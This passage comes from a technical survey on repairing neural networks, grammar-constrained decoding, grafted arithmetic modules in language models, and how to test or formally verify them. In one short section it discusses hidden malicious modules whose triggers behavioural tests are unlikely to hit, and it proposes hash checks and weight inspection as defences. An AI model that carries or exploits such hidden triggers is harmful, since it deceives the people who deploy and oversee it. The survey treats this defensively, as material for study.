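where both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the output must lie between 0 and 2. At (0.9, 0.9) the output is 1.7 + 0.9 = 2.6. Where both units are on, the output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which ranges from 0 to 3. Subtracting a third of it therefore brings the whole region within the limits. The patch printed in the paper, −½x₁ − ½x₂, corrects the high values but breaks the lower limit: at (0.25, 0.4) it changes the output from 0.15 to −0.175. Checking the corners would have caught this error.

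REASSURE uses a gate that equals 1 inside the repaired region and falls steeply to 0 outside it, much like the gate of a grafted module. Fu and Li prove that regions that don't touch the repaired one keep exactly the same outputs, and that correct neighbouring regions stay correct if the gate is steep enough. On a simplified version of ACAS Xu, REASSURE repaired all 87 faulty regions and broke none of the 79 correct ones tested. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%.

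Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, change weights instead. Changing a weight normally affects both the values of the units and which units are on, and the second effect makes exact repair impractical. Their method therefore uses the original network to determine which units are on and an edited copy to compute the values. The output then varies linearly with changes to any one layer, so a standard optimisation method can find the smallest change to that layer that satisfies the rule, or prove that none exists.

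They used this method to make an ACAS Xu network obey a safety rule on ten two-dimensional slices of its five-dimensional input space. The repair also fixed 5,176 of 5,466 known violations elsewhere. It broke none of 5,466 points that had been correct, while fine-tuning broke 650 of them. The proof covers only the ten slices, a small part of the input space, and 290 of the known violations outside them remained. On Fu and Li's simplified ACAS Xu, repairing all 87 regions with this method reduced accuracy to 85.6%.

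Neither region proof applies directly to a language model, because the softmax in attention isn't linear within regions. Repairs also depend on the network's other weights, so fine-tuning can invalidate them.

| Design | Measured or expected cost | Guarantee after the host is fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering scores | 0.26 ms per input for ACAS Xu, 0.82 ms for an image network with 24 million weights | Still holds |
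| Compiled logical rule | Grows with the size of the circuit | Still holds |
| Projection | 2.7 ms instead of 0.2 ms in the vehicle test | Still holds |
| Patch network | About 66 new weights per region, in a network with about 3,000 | Needs a new proof |
| Two copies of the network | Twice as many weights | Needs a new proof |

### Blocking invalid tokens

Constrained decoding is the clearest case of a compiled specification in deployed language models. Developers write a grammar for the output, such as the rules of the database language SQL. Software compiles the grammar into an automaton or parser, which tracks the text so far and determines which tokens may come next. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models, include such software. This software usually runs as ordinary code beside the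 network rather than as weights, but it enforces a specification in the same way as the layers above.

Before each token is chosen, the software sets the probability of every invalid token to zero and rescales the others to sum to one. A token is valid if some permitted text begins with the text so far followed by that token.

Özgü and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny grammar that permits 00000, or a 1 followed by any four binary digits. The automaton needs to remember only the first digit and the number of digits written:

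| Text so far | Permitted next token |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 or 1 |
| 0, 00, 000 or 0000 | 0 |
| 1 and up to three more digits | 0 or 1 |
| Five digits | End of text |

Every finished output obeys the grammar, although a length limit can still cut a text off in the middle.

The grammar permits 17 strings. If the model assigns equal probability to all 32 five-digit strings, each permitted string should have probability 1/17 once the others are excluded. But masking allows both digits at the first step, so the model writes a 0 half the time, and the automaton then forces the other four zeros. The string 00000 therefore gets probability 1/2, and each of the other 16 gets 1/32. The KL divergence of the masked probabilities from the correct ones is about 0.47.

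One can correct this by multiplying each token's probability by the chance that the model, after that token, would finish a valid text without help. After a 0 this chance is 1/16, and after a 1 it is 1. The probabilities of the two first digits are then in the correct ratio, 1 to 16.

For real grammars nobody can calculate this chance exactly, so Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate it from the parser's state and the next token. Across 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, their simpler version reduced the average KL divergence from 0.16 to 0.04, with no loss of speed. It did worse than plain masking on two of the 14. Training for each new grammar requires 1,000 sample texts and takes up to five minutes.

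Constrained decoders are hard to build mainly because a model's tokens don't match the grammar's symbols. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that one token may contain several symbols or only a fragment of one. The software must work out in advance how each token in the vocabulary affects the parser. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports that generation can then be almost as fast as without a grammar. The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that this ruled out services such as OpenAI's, which didn't provide them at the time.

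Masking can also change the meaning of an answer. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model describing a success. The model's most likely next words are "great" and "huge", but the grammar permits neither. The most likely permitted word is "real", which leads to "real disaster", whereas choosing "major" would have led to "major success".

### Training through the layer

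If developers train a host with an enforcing layer attached, the rule holds throughout training. But the loss measures only the corrected output, which can hide the host's mistakes. In the haemoglobin example, the projection turns both (13, 15) and (10, 18) into (14, 14). Both outputs have the same loss, so training doesn't push the host towards the smaller violation. If developers later remove the layer, the host may break the rule badly.

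Leino and colleagues found no clear advantage to ordinary training through their layer compared with attaching it afterwards. But Min and Azizan saw a benefit when they fitted a curve to data only from the middle of its range. Over the full range, the average squared error was 0.16 with the layer and 1.85 for a plain network, because the limits enforced by the layer supplied information where there were no examples.

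A host can also satisfy a rule trivially. Min and Azizan point out that a network that always outputs the same number below 1 satisfies the rule "stay below 1". Likewise, if a grammar for lists of names permits an empty list, a model can satisfy it without finding any names.

Tuccio and colleagues' experiments show how this affects language models. They trained models under a grammar without giving them correct answers, using two rewards computed by a frozen copy of the original model. One reward is higher when the output is probable given the input, and the other when the copy can reconstruct the input from the output. The table gives F1 scores for two tasks, finding names in a text and assigning scientific abstracts to topics:

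| Reward | Names, model with 8 billion weights | Topics, model with 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.752 | 0.384 |
| Probable output | 0.861 | 0.288 |
| Recoverable input | 0.597 | 0.309 |
| Both | 0.787 | 0.394 |

All these outputs obey the grammar, but three of the six trained models did worse than their untrained versions. The researchers found that the first reward favours uninformative outputs, while the second favours tokens that lead into unsuitable parts of the grammar. Training with both rewards improved on the untrained model in all nine combinations of task and model size, by 9.8 points on average, though a new grammar requires new training.

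### What the output layer can't check

These modules can guarantee the form or range of an output, and its relation to inputs that are already symbolic or numerical. The ACAS Xu rules work because the distances and speeds are given as numbers. If a trained network estimated them from camera images, the layer would enforce the rules for the estimated situation, and an error in the estimated distance could keep the relevant rule from applying.

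A grammar can keep every transfer a banking assistant makes at or below $10,000, but if a customer writes "send Anna a hundred" and the model enters 1,000, the grammar still accepts the transfer. The bank could also ask the customer to type the amount into a separate field, and the module could then check that the two amounts match exactly.

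## Checking the assembled model, and the case for calling outside code

A proof about an output module holds whatever the host's weights are. A module inside the host depends on the trained layers around it, so developers also have to check the assembled model. The main checks differ in what they leave open:

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about the module | Correct output for every input in the guaranteed domain | Whether the host supplies the right inputs and uses the output |
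| Test of every input in a finite domain | Correct answers for all of them, as tested | Other surrounding text and other machines |
| Test of a random sample | A likely upper limit on the failure rate | Rare inputs, and inputs that someone chooses on purpose |
| Comparison with the host on unrelated text | How much the module disturbs text of that kind | Text that resembles the trigger |

Sah's module for logical formulas can be tested completely because it handles only 576 formulas. Each formula has three true-or-false values (8 combinations), an optional NOT before each value (8 combinations), and two operators chosen from AND, OR and XOR (9 combinations), and 8 × 8 × 9 = 576. The module passed the test on all of them, while the unmodified Granite answered 13.3% correctly. But the model reads whole prompts, not just formulas, so an untested prompt format could still cause an error.

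Arithmetic soon has too many cases to test exhaustively. At a thousand sums per second, adding all four trillion pairs of signed six-digit numbers would take about 127 years. Testing each column separately is much faster. For positive numbers, a column's result depends on two digits and an incoming carry, which gives 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. If every column passes all 200 and nothing else affects it, every sum is correct. In a network, rounding and normalisation can also affect a column, so someone still has to prove that they never change its result.

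### A fault that 3,000 tests missed

If a system fails on a share p of inputs, it passes all n independent random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A perfect score on 3,000 sums therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1% for sums drawn in the same way.

All ten of Rivadeneira Quintero's addition modules got such a score, but each can fail when the digits in each of several consecutive columns sum to 9. The number of columns needed ranges from five to eight, depending on the module.

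The test had 100 sums at each length from 1 to 30 digits. A run of five columns can start in n − 4 places in an n-digit sum, if n is at least 5. Over all lengths, this gives 1 + 2 + … + 26 = 351 places, or 35,100 for the whole test. Two random digits sum to 9 about one time in ten, so the expected number of such runs is

`35,100 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.35`

A run of eight has n − 7 possible starting places, or 27,600 in the whole test, and the expected number is

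`27,600 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003`

A run causes an error only if a carry enters it from the right, which happens about half the time. The test therefore had roughly a one-in-six chance of exposing a module that fails at five columns, and a one-in-7,000 chance of exposing one that fails at eight. Finding the eight-column fault with 95% probability would take about 27 million random 30-digit sums.

A person can find it with one sum, such as

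`555555555 + 444444445 = 1000000000`

When two nine-digit numbers are added and the units column adds up to 10 and each of the other eight columns to 9, the carry has to pass through all eight. About 5,000 sums of this type would cover every place where a carry can start and stop in numbers of up to 30 digits. Developers can design this test because they know which algorithm the module uses, but they might not know which sums to test in a trained adder.

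Tests for side effects also have gaps. Rivadeneira Quintero made the full comparison on Wikipedia text for only two of the ten addition modules. One left the predictions identical at all 1,023,000 positions. The other changed the most likely token at three positions, where the host's leading candidates were almost tied. For the other eight modules, the only checks are the agent's own.

Sah also measured what the module itself adds to each token's score, and found it to be exactly zero on all prompts outside the module's domain. This test is stricter than comparing the generated text, because a small change in scores often leaves the chosen token the same.

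### Changes that can void a check

A check applies only to the weights, software and hardware it was run on. Later fine-tuning can invalidate it, and so can changes that involve no training. For example, some of Rivadeneira Quintero's multiplication modules stopped working when they were moved to an Apple laptop.

The order in which a chip adds numbers can also change the result. In Sah's 32-bit example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 a hundred times and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0 instead of 100, because the format can't represent odd numbers just above 16,777,216 and each added 1 rounds away. Adding the ones together first gives the correct answer. Different kernels, the low-level programs that perform a network's operations, may use different orders. Sah proves that in Qwen this effect can change a token's score by at most about 0.005 when the module is idle and the chip adds in 32-bit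 precision.

Quantisation does far more damage. It saves memory by storing weights as small whole numbers that share a scale. The gains in Sah's ladder can span a factor of about a billion, but an 8-bit number has only 127 positive levels. If one scale covers the whole ladder, every gain below about 1/254 of the largest rounds to zero, and the module misreads its column sums. Quantising only the host avoids this.

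| Change | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Module weights in 8 or 4 bits | Errors of 37.4 and 81.0, when a carry tolerates less than 0.5 |
| Host in 8 or 4 bits, module in 32 bits | Granite got all five multiplications right that had failed in BF16; its science score went from 75.5% to 75.0% and 65.0% |
| Kernels from PyTorch's compiler | Closed gates still gave exactly zero |

Model merging, which usually averages the weights of two versions of a model, is another risk. Neither Sah nor Rivadeneira Quintero reports testing it. If only one version contains a module and the merging software treats the missing weights in the other as zeros, averaging halves every weight in the module. In Towell and Shavlik's "and" unit, the weights fall from 4 to 2 and the threshold from 6 to 3. With both inputs on, the output falls from 0.88 to 0.73, and with one input on, it rises from 0.12 to 0.27. Later units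 may then produce wrong outputs.

Developers can avoid this by merging only the host's weights and copying the module over unchanged. They would still have to retest the interface, because the merged host produces different activations. The closest reported case is the conflict between Rivadeneira Quintero's multiplication and object-tracking modules in Gemma.

### Behaviour that tests never trigger

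Behavioural tests can't rule out a hidden malicious module like the one Sah warns about. If nobody knows the trigger, a test set probably won't contain it, just as the random sums were unlikely to contain a long carry.

Sah therefore recommends checking a downloaded model's provenance and inspecting its weights. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, shows whether the file is the one the developer published. Rivadeneira Quintero used hashes to confirm that 45 modules rebuilt on other machines were identical to the originals. But a matching hash doesn't show that the original was safe, so someone also has to look for structures in the weights that ordinary training is unlikely to produce.

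### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians make mistakes in proofs, and compilers can have bugs. A proof assistant reduces both risks by accepting a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs a good task for language models, since the proof assistant rejects any invalid proof they write.

CompCert, which translates C into machine code, is the standard example of a verified compiler. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes it as one of the first major successes in verifying large software. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

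An equivalent compiler for neural networks would need a theorem of the form

`run(compile(p), x) = p(x)`

for every program p in its language and every input x in the guaranteed domain. Here "run" has to mean the rounded arithmetic of real hardware, including the order of additions. Sah's compiler doesn't have such a proof, and Gross's model-checking method has so far covered small decision-making networks.

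Machine-checked proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce. Verifying the seL4 kernel took experts 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications and proved that no input of up to 64 MB causes a crash.

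According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs are about 180 million lines long, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The addition modules had the same gap between tests and proofs, but these bugs were in software that people already use.

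These proofs have limits that would also apply to a compiled module. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the proofs cover specified entry points and a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. They also mainly rule out crashes, whereas an adder has to return the right number.

Sah's module in Granite has about 1.3 million non-zero weights, many of them in repeated patterns. A machine-checked proof of the module now seems feasible if someone first writes an exact model of the graphics card's arithmetic. The host model would still have no specification to be proved against. Easier proofs also help ordinary code, the main alternative to compiled modules. OpenNET reports that Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python, using the verification tool Verus.

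### Why not just call a calculator?

A language model doesn't need arithmetic in its weights if it can call a program. In Sah's comparison, a simple router outside the model detected each sum and passed it to Python. This setup got every sum right, which neither grafted model did, and required no new weights.

Code has other advantages that these scores don't show. Python's whole numbers have no fixed length limit, whereas Sah estimates that a module for 18-digit arithmetic would need 44 layers, more than Granite's 40. Programmers can read the code, test it separately and correct it without changing the model. Tool calls can also be logged, so if the model sends 47 + 58 instead of 47 + 85, an operator can see the mistake. A module's inputs are harder to inspect because they are encoded in the host's activations.

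But a calculator doesn't solve the interface problem, because something must still recognise the request and copy the numbers correctly. In the earlier example, outside code that prevented only lost or overridden results would raise the guarantee from 96.5% to 97%.

Sah's replies to this objection hold only in certain settings. One reply is that some operators forbid models to run outside code, because an attacker who influences the model's text might misuse that code. This risk is a good reason to avoid a general Python interpreter, which may be able to open files or contact other machines, but a weak reason to avoid a fixed calculator that accepts two numbers and returns one.

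The reply is strongest where the software accepts only standard model weights, but there the module uses much more memory. Sah's models must be padded with zeros to load in unmodified software, which raises Granite's memory use from 6.8 to 19.2 GiB and Qwen's from 7.9 to 24.7 GiB. A compact version takes 7.9 and 10.7 GiB respectively but requires special code to run. Rivadeneira Quintero's modules also need a custom code file, and an operator who permits code like this could probably permit a calculator too.

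Another reply is that a module doesn't interrupt generation. A server usually writes text for many users at once, and a tool call means pausing one user's text, running the tool and resuming. Avoiding this could help a busy service whose answers contain many small sums. But the module slows down text that contains no sums. Even in the compact version, with the module in BF16, a 2,048-token prompt takes Granite 130 milliseconds instead of 96, and Qwen 434 instead of 291. Sah gives no timings for the router, so we don't know how common sums must be before the module is faster.

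Keeping everything in one checkpoint, the file that stores a model's weights, helps developers who distribute models without controlling where they run. Users can't forget to install the calculator, and one hash covers both the calculator and the model. A company that runs its own servers gains little from this, because it already has to install other software alongside the model. Calling Python wouldn't help researchers who want to know whether a pretrained transformer can compute exactly, because Python would do the computation instead of the transformer.

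A differentiable module also helps to train the interface, but developers could then replace it with an ordinary calculator, as Saldyt and Kambhampati propose.

The choice also depends on how much memory the tool needs. In *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) study models that carry a fixed number of bits from one step to the next. They prove that such a model can absorb any tool with limited memory and a limited set of messages. If the tool has 1,024 possible memory states, the model needs ten extra bits plus a small constant. But an unlimited external tape lets a small controller run any algorithm. The theorems don't cover transformers that can reread all their earlier text, and they concern what a model can compute in principle, not what it can learn. For recurrent models, they imply that building in a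 small calculator takes few extra bits, but that no fixed set of weights can replace a tool with unlimited memory.
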